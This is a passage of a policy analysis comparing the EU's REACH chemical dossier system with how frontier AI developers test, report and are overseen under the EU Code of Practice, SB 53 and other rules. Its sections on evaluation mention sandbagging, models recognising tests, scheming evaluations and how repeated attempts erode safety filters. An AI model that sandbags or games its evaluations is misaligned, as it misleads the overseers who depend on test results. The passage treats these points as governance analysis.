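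The EU's closest counterpart to a REACH dossier is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories of the Code send to the AI Office. The Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report must contain all relevant test results and describe how testers drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. In this respect the Code requires more than REACH, which requires only study summaries in the dossier.

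California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer's report on a new frontier model must summarise its risk assessment results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also publish its safety framework, review it yearly and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). JD Supra's *California SB 53* adds that a developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and keeps the original for five years.

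| Document | What the regulator receives | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under the EU Code | The unredacted text, within five business days of internal approval | A summary, where the risks make one necessary |
| Model Report under the EU Code | The full text by the time of release, with redactions only for national security | A summary, where the risks make one necessary |
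| Framework and model report under SB 53 | The published version | The published version, possibly redacted |
| Summaries of risks from internal use under SB 53 | Yes | No |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries |
| System card | The published version | The published version |

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California exempts incident reports from its public records laws. Summaries of internal use also go privately to government, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

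The AI Office receives more detailed evidence than outside researchers do. Studies that grade developers on public documents may give a low mark to a company that tested its models thoroughly but disclosed little.

### Which risks the reports cover

The Future of Life Institute lists the tests each company reported for its flagship model. All three leading US developers have released newer models since, but the comparison still shows how much the companies' reports differ in scope.

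| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Together with deception |
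| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | One score, outside any risk assessment | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |

This is a completeness check, and a "yes" can represent very different amounts of work. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to obtain dangerous help from its model. It also ran long virology tasks and tested whether the model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. xAI reported scores on question sets about laboratory protocols, cloning and dual-use chemistry, and compared them with other models' scores.

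Researchers have proposed standard formats that would make such reports easier to compare. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends a short template that developers can fill in without running costly extra tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project that collects published results, scores how completely developers report them. It also warns that a company could present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, although the score covers only the documentation. REACH had the same problem when dossiers passed the completeness check and then failed on content.

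### How reviewers graded the evidence

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practices |
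|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore reach three times the median score by adopting practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing. The gap was largest for governance, where companies can copy other industries, and smallest for risk analysis, where some of the methods do not exist yet. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories.

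These scores measure written commitments. A company could test carefully under a vague policy or ignore a precise one, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. The benchmark was also demanding because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to practice. Its reviewers, a panel of seven outside experts, graded companies on the risk assessments they had carried out for their flagship models, as well as on their frameworks:

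| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Alibaba and Z.ai | F | D- |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F |

Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute could not verify what companies told it. It also campaigns on AI risk. Companies get credit on two of the index's 37 indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but these two indicators do not count towards the grades in the table.

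The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The grades for risk assessment are more independent.

Neither study can show whether legal duties have improved the evidence. Eight companies appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. Four received a lower overall grade in the second edition, and one received a higher grade. The EU duties applied throughout this period, without penalties. But the overall grade also covers matters such as military contracts and whistleblowing, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions.

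### What developers use in place of a new test

AI developers fill gaps with substitutes much like those in REACH dossiers, mostly without a rule that says when they may.

| Kind of evidence | Chemical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | A 90-day rodent study by an OECD method | Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises |
| Results from another product | A study of a similar solvent | A laboratory trial that used an older Gemini model |
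| Prediction | Toxicity estimated from chemical structure | A trend in scores across successive models |
| Expert judgement | An argument that weighs several imperfect studies | A company officer's view of whether a model could replace researchers |
| Reason not to test | The substance explodes on contact with water | The exercise needs internet access, which testers would not allow |

#### Results from an earlier model

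Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its tests. The evidence in that report includes preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The trial compared people who could use language models, including the still older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people who had only the internet.

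A trial of whether a model gives novices dangerous help is expensive and slow, so there is a good case for reusing its results for later models. If the old model gave dangerous help, a more capable successor probably would too, but a finding that it gave little help is weak evidence about the successor.

Anthropic made a safer comparison for Claude Opus 4.7. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, and one reason it gave was that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed.

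An uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. None of the nine companies reported one for its flagship model, though Google DeepMind did test how far Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate human participants' beliefs. Anthropic had previously run uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had not mentioned one since GPT-5. Developers are thus most likely to borrow results from other models for uplift trials, the tests that come closest to measuring real-world harm.

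#### Predictions and expert judgement

Developers know from scaling laws that performance tends to rise predictably with model size, data and compute. In principle, they could test small models and forecast what a large one will be able to do, much as chemists predict toxicity from structure. The institute's comparison lists no developer that did this instead of testing a flagship model. Under the Code, signatories should estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, but they must still evaluate the finished model.

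Anthropic tracked a combined capability score across its models to judge whether Opus 4.7 was speeding up AI research, and found no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, who judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff, particularly senior researchers. The officer based this on talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic tested the model on coding and research tasks as well, but these did not decide its conclusion.

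There is a reasonable case for relying on the judgement of a company's own staff, since people who see the model at work every day may notice weaknesses that a short test misses. But outsiders cannot repeat their observations, and they work for the company whose model they are judging. A REACH registrant can likewise choose the assessor who reviews its dossier.

#### Leaving a test out

Google DeepMind omitted two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because they required internet access. Readers can assess this waiver because they know what is missing and why. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 does not mention manipulation, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI thought the risk was low, had no good test, or ran a test and did not report it. REACH at least requires companies to give a reason for omitting data, although the German auditors found that many of the reasons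 were poor.

### The Code's rule on similar models

The Code of Practice has its own version of read-across, which lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that qualifies as a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk.

The Code sets these conditions for the reference model:

- The developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
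- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

For the new model, the conditions are:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
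- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A developer that meets them does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for all its risks, the developer also need not publish a summary of its Model Report. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little more to do for the two smaller models if they have similar safeguards.

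The rule is stricter than read-across because the developer has to run at least some tests on the new model, whereas a chemical company can fill an endpoint entirely with studies of another substance. It also allows inference only from a model that is at least as capable, so it would not allow inference from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a stronger successor.

The weak point is the exception for older models, which allows a model released before July 2025 to serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. Grandfathering can therefore also affect the evidence on later models, but only those no more capable than the old one. Developers should rarely be able to use the exception at the frontier, where each model outperforms the last.

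A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped. During that time, people may be using a model whose safety case depends on a comparison that is no longer valid.

### Why a valid test is hard to specify

Official toxicity methods prescribe much of a study's design, whereas the Code requires only that AI evaluations be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. These aims are sensible, but two competent teams could meet them in very different ways.

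Results from tests with the same name may not be comparable. In each Cybench exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used 35 of the exercises and reported a success rate of 96% on a single try. Meta reported results for between one and 30 tries, and let its model submit up to 100 answers per exercise. A regulator comparing the two models would need both companies to use the same settings.

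#### Drawing out a model's abilities

Testers can raise a model's score by giving it better tools, more time or clearer instructions. They can also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. This is demanding because a company has to guess how skilled an attacker might be.

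More computing time does not guarantee a higher score. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyberattack tests with Deep Think, a mode that gives the model longer to reason, than without it. If the company had tested only the mode it expected to be strongest, it would have understated the danger.

Developers sometimes respond to an inconclusive result by assuming the model is dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied stronger protections anyway. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute to an attack with such weapons and also added safeguards. This is a sound response to uncertainty, but the case that the model is safe then depends on evidence that the safeguards work.

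#### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Anthropic reported that the newest models had saturated nearly all Cybench-style hacking exercises, and GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional-level set.

Unlike a 90-day rodent study, a capability test can become saturated as models improve. A saturated test can still show that a model is capable, but not how much more capable it is than the last one or how far it is from a higher danger threshold. This also affects the Code's rule on similar models, because two models that both score 96% may look equal when one is much more dangerous. The Code's requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should help, provided that someone keeps making harder ones.

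#### One success or consistent success

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that figure can leave out. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote four versions each of 136 problems and asked 18 models every question six times.

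Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly all six times and the fourth version five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, a single-try score of 96%. But if someone picks four of its six answers to the fourth version at random, the chance that all four are correct is:

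C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 ≈ 33%

The other three versions each contribute 100%, so the model's score for consistency on this family is also 33%.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable. Most of the mistakes were on questions about images.

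These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original versions of the questions correctly, but the researchers did not test whether the volunteers were consistent.

The study did not test dangerous capabilities, but the distinction matters for them. If a model helps with an attack once in many tries, that may be enough to cause concern, since an attacker can try again. Testers of a safeguard need to know whether it works every time. If a filter blocks 96% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 16 times has about a 48% chance of getting through at least once. A report that gives only the single-try figure understates both the model's dangerous abilities and the weaknesses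 of its safeguards.

#### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and it may deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging). The Code requires developers to minimise this risk. Google DeepMind, for example, ran automated checks for sandbagging and had staff read some of its model's transcripts for signs that the model had recognised a test.

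A low score on a dangerous-capability test is harder to trust than a high one, because a model can hide an ability by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) more easily than it can fake an ability it lacks.

Tests can also miss behaviour because they are too short. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not detected. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

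### When developers test and report

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after broad use of the model inside the company. Outside evaluators finished testing Meta's Muse Spark before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say which came first.

The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. OpenAI's July account gives some support to the opposite view, that gradual use reveals problems tests miss. A company can follow both approaches if it runs the tests it has, starts with a small group of users and then tests again. The argument for gradual use is a weaker defence of broad internal use before the outside tests are complete.

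The Code does not clearly forbid OpenAI's order of events. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at chosen points during development. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its report the day it deploys a model, which leaves outsiders no time to examine the evidence before people start using the model.

EU reports can also arrive after a launch. A developer may delay submitting its Model Report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not include the detailed test results, so the regulator could have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

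A developer can also change a model after testing it. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes in its documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had tested.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can bring specialist skills and have less reason than developers do to want a reassuring result. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested biological capabilities, Irregular tested cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested biological and cyber capabilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber capabilities. Apollo did not find that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it was compared with.

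Their access varies between developers:

| Developer | Access to the model | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version without refusal training or filters, and its written reasoning on request | More than two weeks, up to three | Company must approve findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind | Version with safety filters off | More than two weeks, up to three | Company publishes its own summary |
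| Anthropic | Pre-release versions for AISI, with full reasoning for its alignment tests | Not specified | Evaluator may publish after company review |
| Meta | Version without refusal training or filters | Not specified | Not specified |

Three weeks is short by the Code's own standard, which gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That period includes designing and debugging the tests as well as running them and analysing the results, so an evaluator with a finished test may need less time. However, a new model with unfamiliar abilities is more likely to need a new test, and a fixed three-week limit does the most harm in that case.

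Payment complicates the evaluators' independence. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says payment never depends on the result. It listed CAISI, AISI and the nonprofit METR as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio. Under the Code, an evaluator that depends financially on the developer is not independent. One paid contract need not create dependence, but a small firm that earns most of its income from a few AI companies might find it hard to publish a damaging result.

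Testing a model is also different from reviewing the developer's own tests, which means checking whether the company ran its evaluations properly and drew fair conclusions from them. The index found no mention of such a review for any of the nine flagship models. The evidence on them is therefore much like a REACH study that the registrant has scored for itself.

US state laws differ on whether to require outside review. CSIS reports that California and New York dropped mandatory third-party evaluation from their bills and ask developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois kept a requirement in SB 315, under which large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will examine whether the company has met its obligations under its safety framework, but need not test the model again.

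Government institutes depend less on developers' money but still rely on their cooperation. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI says that some findings from CAISI and AISI are kept out of public reports at the institutes' request.

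## Checking, correcting and updating what firms submit

Few outsiders have yet reviewed how AI developers test their own models. ECHA has reviewed chemical companies' data since 2009, but mostly after their products had passed the completeness check and entered the market. It has never examined the content of most dossiers. A solvent can therefore usually reach the market with a bad argument in one field of its dossier, though leaving that field empty can keep it off.

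| Check | What ECHA wants to know | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Does the dossier contain every required element? | All 13,978 dossiers received, including updates |
| Compliance check | Does the content meet the legal requirements? | 214, covering nearly 1,200 dossiers |
| Study audit | Did the laboratory follow good laboratory practice? | 12 requested |

The figures come from ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and, for compliance checks, from ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). Only the study audit examines the laboratory that did the work as well as the company's summary. ECHA picked 11 of the 12 audits at random and requested the other because of a specific concern.

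### Completeness checks by hand

Until June 2016, ECHA relied on software alone to determine whether a dossier was complete. Companies that registered for the 2010 and 2013 deadlines got their registration numbers this way.

ECHA staff now check dossiers by hand for irrelevant content, a vague description of the substance, an inadequate reason for omitting a test, or a missing chemical safety report. In the first months of these checks, ECHA rejected 42 dossiers, or 0.5% of those submitted in the period, according to the European Commission. Fourteen were new registrations, which did not receive a registration number. The other 28 were updates, so ECHA disregarded the new information but left the old registration in place.

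The low rejection rate understates the effect of the checks, because ECHA rejects a dossier only after giving the company a chance to correct it. In 2025 it checked 31% of dossiers by hand, asked for corrections 639 times and refused 151 registrations. The refusals were far fewer than the requests, and some were for unpaid fees, so most companies asked for a correction seem to have made one. Their corrections may still have been weak. The checks do not cover scientific merit, so a company can pass with a wrong but intelligible reason for omitting a test.

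ECHA also began applying the manual check to older dossiers after its Board of Appeal confirmed that it could. As a result, ECHA had revoked three registration numbers by the time of the Commission's 2018 review. Without these rechecks, the companies that registered first, which sold the largest volumes, would have kept registrations that had passed only the weakest check.

### Raising the minimum from 5% to 20%

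REACH originally required ECHA to check the compliance of at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Officials planning ECHA's staffing assumed that about 30% of dossiers would fail. Legislators expected that checks on a small sample, backed by national penalties, would be enough to make the other companies comply.

By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked more than the required 5% of dossiers in the top tonnage band, but many of the checks were narrow. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018) describes 1,464 checks in the three years after the 2010 deadline. Software selected many of the dossiers, and ECHA often requested only one or two pieces of information in the resulting decisions. By 2017 it requested an average of five per decision. Checks of a single endpoint counted towards the 5% minimum as well as checks of whole dossiers, so ECHA could meet it without examining most of what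 those dossiers contained.

The 2019 *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, by ECHA and the European Commission, conceded that the original approach had not secured compliance, citing the German audits and ECHA's own checks. Companies had used far more adaptations than legislators expected, often with little scientific justification, and each adaptation took longer to assess than a standard study. Companies had also proposed far fewer tests than expected. Officials had projected 4,856 testing proposals by 2016, but ECHA dealt with 1,080. The projection was too high partly because it counted some shared proposals once for every company involved.

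Under the plan, software groups chemicals with similar structures, and ECHA's staff then sort the substances in each group into three categories:

- Authorities already know enough about the hazard to start regulating the substance.
- The substance is a low priority for now, because the data show little concern or existing rules are sufficient.
- Nobody can tell without more data, so the substance is a candidate for a compliance check.

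ECHA gave itself until 2023 to do this for substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more, and until 2027 for the rest. It estimated it would have to check about 20% of dossiers, covering 30% of substances. In 2020 the Commission raised the legal minimum from 5% to 20%.

The plan assumed no extra staff, so ECHA had to cut back other work to staff it. The plan also left a long gap between registration and review. A company that registered a high-volume chemical in 2010 could wait 13 years to learn whether ECHA wanted more data. Some companies that registered low-volume chemicals in 2018 may not find out until 2027, 20 years after REACH took effect.

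### How much ECHA has checked

Between 2009 and the end of 2025, ECHA checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, according to ChemRadar. Coverage is higher for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell put it at 34% by the end of 2024.

These percentages overstate the number of separate reviews, because a single check can count for every company that shares the same hazard data. The 214 checks in 2025 covered nearly 1,200 dossiers but only 196 substances. ECHA had completed 222 checks in 2017, before the action plan, so the yearly number has not grown. Part of the rise in coverage probably reflects a change in 2019, when ECHA began sending its decisions to every company that shared the data instead of mainly to the one that led the registration. All of those companies are then legally required to respond.

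ECHA did adopt more compliance decisions, rising from 139 in 2017 to 208 in 2025. But it concluded slightly fewer full checks than the 200 it had planned, which it attributed to changes in its teams' capacity and to computer problems.

#### Why the failure rate is so high

By the end of 2017, 69% of ECHA's checks in the top tonnage band and 77% in the band below had found at least one failure. ECHA says it chose most of these dossiers because it suspected gaps.

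The failure rate among flagged dossiers can be very different from the rate among all dossiers. Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 dossiers have a serious gap, and ECHA's software flags 240 of them along with 70 of the 700 sound ones. If staff check only the 310 flagged dossiers, they will find serious gaps in 77% of them, although the true rate is 30%. With a less accurate screen, staff could find the same 77% when the true rate is much higher.

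Checking suspicious dossiers is a sensible use of limited staff, but the results can't be used to estimate how many dossiers are good. The German audits are a better guide because BfR did not select dossiers for suspected gaps. A regulator that wanted to target suspicious dossiers and also estimate overall quality could reserve a small part of its checks for dossiers picked at random, as ECHA did with some of its first checks between 2008 and 2010.

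### After a dossier fails

When a check finds a gap, ECHA sends the company a draft decision. By 2016, ECHA had dropped 378 cases after this stage, mainly because the company had fixed the problem by updating its dossier.

In other cases, national authorities can propose changes to the draft decision, and their representatives must agree unanimously before ECHA can adopt it. Otherwise, the case goes to the European Commission. The Commission received 216 cases because the representatives disagreed over how to test for reproductive toxicity, and some were still waiting in 2017. ECHA usually adopts a compliance decision the year after it starts the check, and the company then needs time to run the study.

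This procedure takes up much of ECHA's capacity. In its 2018 review, the European Commission estimated that compliance checks and testing proposals took the equivalent of 59 full-time staff a year. These staff spent 28% of their effort on scientific assessment and 46% on drafting decisions and getting them adopted. This care may have helped ECHA's decisions survive challenges. Companies had appealed against 43 of 911 compliance decisions by 2016, and the Board of Appeal annulled 13.

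#### Whether companies supply the data

Most companies comply in the end. Companies met 559 (87%) of the 643 compliance decisions that ECHA followed up between 2013 and 2016, 502 of them without further pressure and 57 after a formal statement that they had failed to comply. The text of the Commission's review gives 91%, but the counts in its table support the lower figure.

In 2025 ECHA followed up its information requests on 241 substances. Companies had sent the requested information in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the rest to national authorities for enforcement.

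This may not mean that companies have become less cooperative. ECHA now asks for more in each decision, and a company can fail on one item while supplying the rest. If a company had a 93% chance of satisfying each request, and the chances were independent, it would satisfy all five requests in a typical decision only 70% of the time:

0.93^5 ≈ 0.70

The early decisions, with one or two requests each, were easier to meet in full.

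#### New studies

ECHA's decisions on compliance and testing proposals had led companies to produce 1,907 new studies on the most important endpoints by 2016. For harm to the developing fetus, dossiers contained 369 studies done since REACH began, and 278 of them followed such a decision. Few companies seem to have run this expensive test before ECHA required it or approved their plan. About two-thirds of ECHA's requests for the test were approvals of companies' own proposals, so compliance checks prompted only some of these studies.

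For reproductive toxicity, by contrast, only 19 of 1,017 new studies followed a decision, partly because the dispute over the test method had delayed decisions. The Commission warned against drawing general conclusions from these two endpoints.

### Dossiers that go out of date

Article 22 of REACH requires a company to update a chemical's dossier on its own initiative and "without undue delay" when it finds a new hazard or sells the chemical for a new use.

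By May 2016, companies had never updated about 29,000 registrations, or 64% of the total. ECHA called the low rate of updates the most significant barrier to achieving the law's objectives. However, it had not worked out how many updates to expect, so the figure alone does not prove that companies neglected their duty to update.

An ECHA survey gives better evidence. It found that only a quarter of dossier owners reviewed their data routinely, and three-quarters had no system for managing it. Half of the updates followed a direct request from ECHA, while 10% followed a customer request and 10% an inspection. Hammon's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* reports on another study for ECHA, which found that companies did not know about the duty, were unsure who was responsible for it, or lacked the resources.

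#### Letters from ECHA

Reminders helped. In 2016 ECHA wrote to the registrants of 270 shortlisted substances and invited them to improve their dossiers before it took further action. Companies updated 40% of the dossiers within four months.

That is a good result for the effort of sending a letter, but ECHA had no comparison group of similar companies that received none. The updates also may not have improved the dossiers, and 60% of the dossiers had not changed after four months. The letters probably worked partly because they implied a threat of a compliance check, which companies could take seriously only because ECHA was carrying out such checks.

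#### Fixed deadlines for updates

ECHA had suggested in 2016 that the EU spell out when companies must update, and the European Commission did so in 2020. Cefic's *Brief Recommendations for Keeping REACH Dossiers Up to Date* (2025), a guide from the European chemical industry's trade association, lists the main deadlines:

| What has changed | Time to update the dossier |
|---|---|
| Company details or legal entity | 3 months |
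| A new use, or the end of production | 3 months |
| New information on hazards or risks | 6 months |
| The chemical safety report or guidance on safe use | 12 months |
| Need for one of the more demanding tests | 6 to 12 months |

The deadlines make it easier to prove that an update is late, but they are less effective against companies that never look for new information. A firm that does not follow research on its solvent may not realise it has anything to report.

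There is little sign that the rule has produced more updates. In its 2019 plan, ECHA put the usual number at about 15,000 a year. For 2021 to 2025, CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* gives a total of 45,189, or about 9,000 a year. But the two counts may define an update differently, and 2019 came soon after the final registration deadline, when companies may have had more to correct.

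These later figures come from the June 2026 report in which ECHA listed late updates among its obstacles. In its announcement, reproduced by Certifico (2026), the agency also named the availability and quality of data as a challenge. The report found that company data were still incomplete for some substances, according to *ECHA*, a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade body. CIRS Group adds that ECHA has a backlog of follow-up work, and that most companies registering nanoforms (versions of a substance made of extremely small particles) had not supplied the required toxicity data. Dossiers have improved overall, but after almost two decades ECHA still has to ask companies for information that the law required them to submit at registration.

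### Why ECHA rarely withdraws a registration for bad data

A company with inadequate data keeps its registration in most cases, despite the principle of "no data, no market". According to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, ECHA told national governments that the law does not allow it to revoke the registration of a company that ignores a final decision on its dossier.

ECHA can revoke a registration number for other reasons, such as when a later completeness check finds required elements missing. It made 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations in 2025. Its annual report mentions companies that no longer exist and the enforcement of EU sanctions, but it does not break the decisions down by reason, so the total does not show how often a company lost its registration because of poor data.

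When a company does not supply what ECHA has ordered, the agency informs the authorities in the company's home country, which can impose penalties. Measures vary by country, and in 2019 ECHA was still planning to list them and find out which countries would ban sales of the chemical. According to its action plan, such bans would make enforcement much stronger. In its 2018 review, the Commission found no statistics on how often authorities acted on ECHA's referrals.

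The division of work between ECHA and national authorities also led to a court case. In its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ECHA must itself check the information a company sends in response to a request and can take a further decision on it. ECHA had often used informal statements of non-compliance instead, because they were quicker. The ruling makes ECHA's assessment more formal but leaves penalties to national authorities.

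Once a company is on the market, a serious gap in its evidence may lead only to a long correspondence and perhaps a fine. The company therefore has a much stronger incentive to submit the form on time than to get the science right.

### The reform that the Commission shelved

In April 2025 the European Commission presented two changes to national authorities that would have addressed these weaknesses. Registrations would have expired after ten years, and ECHA would have been able to revoke a registration if the company did not provide sufficient information. H2 Compliance, a consultancy, described the revocation power as a response to persistent non-compliance and said it would need to be transparent and include procedural guarantees.

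ChemSec (2025), an environmental group, welcomed both. It argued that the information in dossiers is often insufficient and out of date, and that authorities depend on it for all their later evaluations. ClientEarth's *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025) called another proposal, for completeness checks at any time, "long overdue". ChemLinked's *EU REACH Revision Faces Industry Backlash at CARACAL-54* reported that industry objected to the cost of the Commission's package. The package also covered subjects such as nanomaterials and customs enforcement, so the objections were not only about the registration changes.

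The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of its impact assessments, rejected a first version of the reform in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose it. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Roswall said companies needed legal certainty and predictability, and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law. The article also mentions growing pressure from political parties and national governments, particularly Germany's.

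The case for revocation is stronger than the case for a ten-year limit. Revocation would affect only companies that had been able to comment on a draft order and then failed to supply the data by the final order's deadline, whereas a ten-year limit would affect every registrant, including those with good dossiers. ECHA had more than 93,000 dossiers on file in 2018. Renewing them over ten years would mean more than 9,000 renewals a year, about two-thirds of the number of dossiers it received in 2025. Without more staff, the agency could check most renewals only for completeness, and companies would have an incentive to resubmit the same data under a new date.

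The Commission can still amend the technical annexes of REACH without a new law. It could require more data for low-volume chemicals this way, but changes to the registration procedure appear to be ruled out. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU suggests using the annexes to require data on newly recognised hazards. The document also describes a significant compliance gap for imports, which the Commission has promised to address through better enforcement.

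### Who checks the evidence on AI models

AI regulators have fewer products to examine than ECHA, and some can test them directly. They differ in whether anyone has to.

| Arrangement | Does someone check that the required document exists? | Does someone review its content? | Can the authority test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | It can, but no minimum applies | Yes |
| California | Yes | Mainly if the attorney general suspects a false statement or a broken commitment | No |
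| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | An auditor examines whether the developer followed its own framework | Not required |
| US federal pre-release access | No fixed document | Depends on the agreement | Yes, if the developer agrees |

#### The EU AI Office

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. It also gained the power to ask a provider, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request or answering it inaccurately.

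The EU has therefore given the AI Office the reverse of ECHA's powers over market access. Developers do not need the office's approval to put a model on the market, but it can seek the removal of a model whose evidence proves inadequate. It can also test models itself, whereas ECHA normally has to order a company to run a test and wait for the result.

The office says it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which it discusses its questions with the provider. It says it already held these dialogues during the year without penalties, and that they may now intensify. If a dialogue did not resolve its concerns, it would use its formal powers. When those powers began, WSGR Data Advisor said it was difficult to predict how the office would use them, and noted that other EU bodies wanted strong enforcement.

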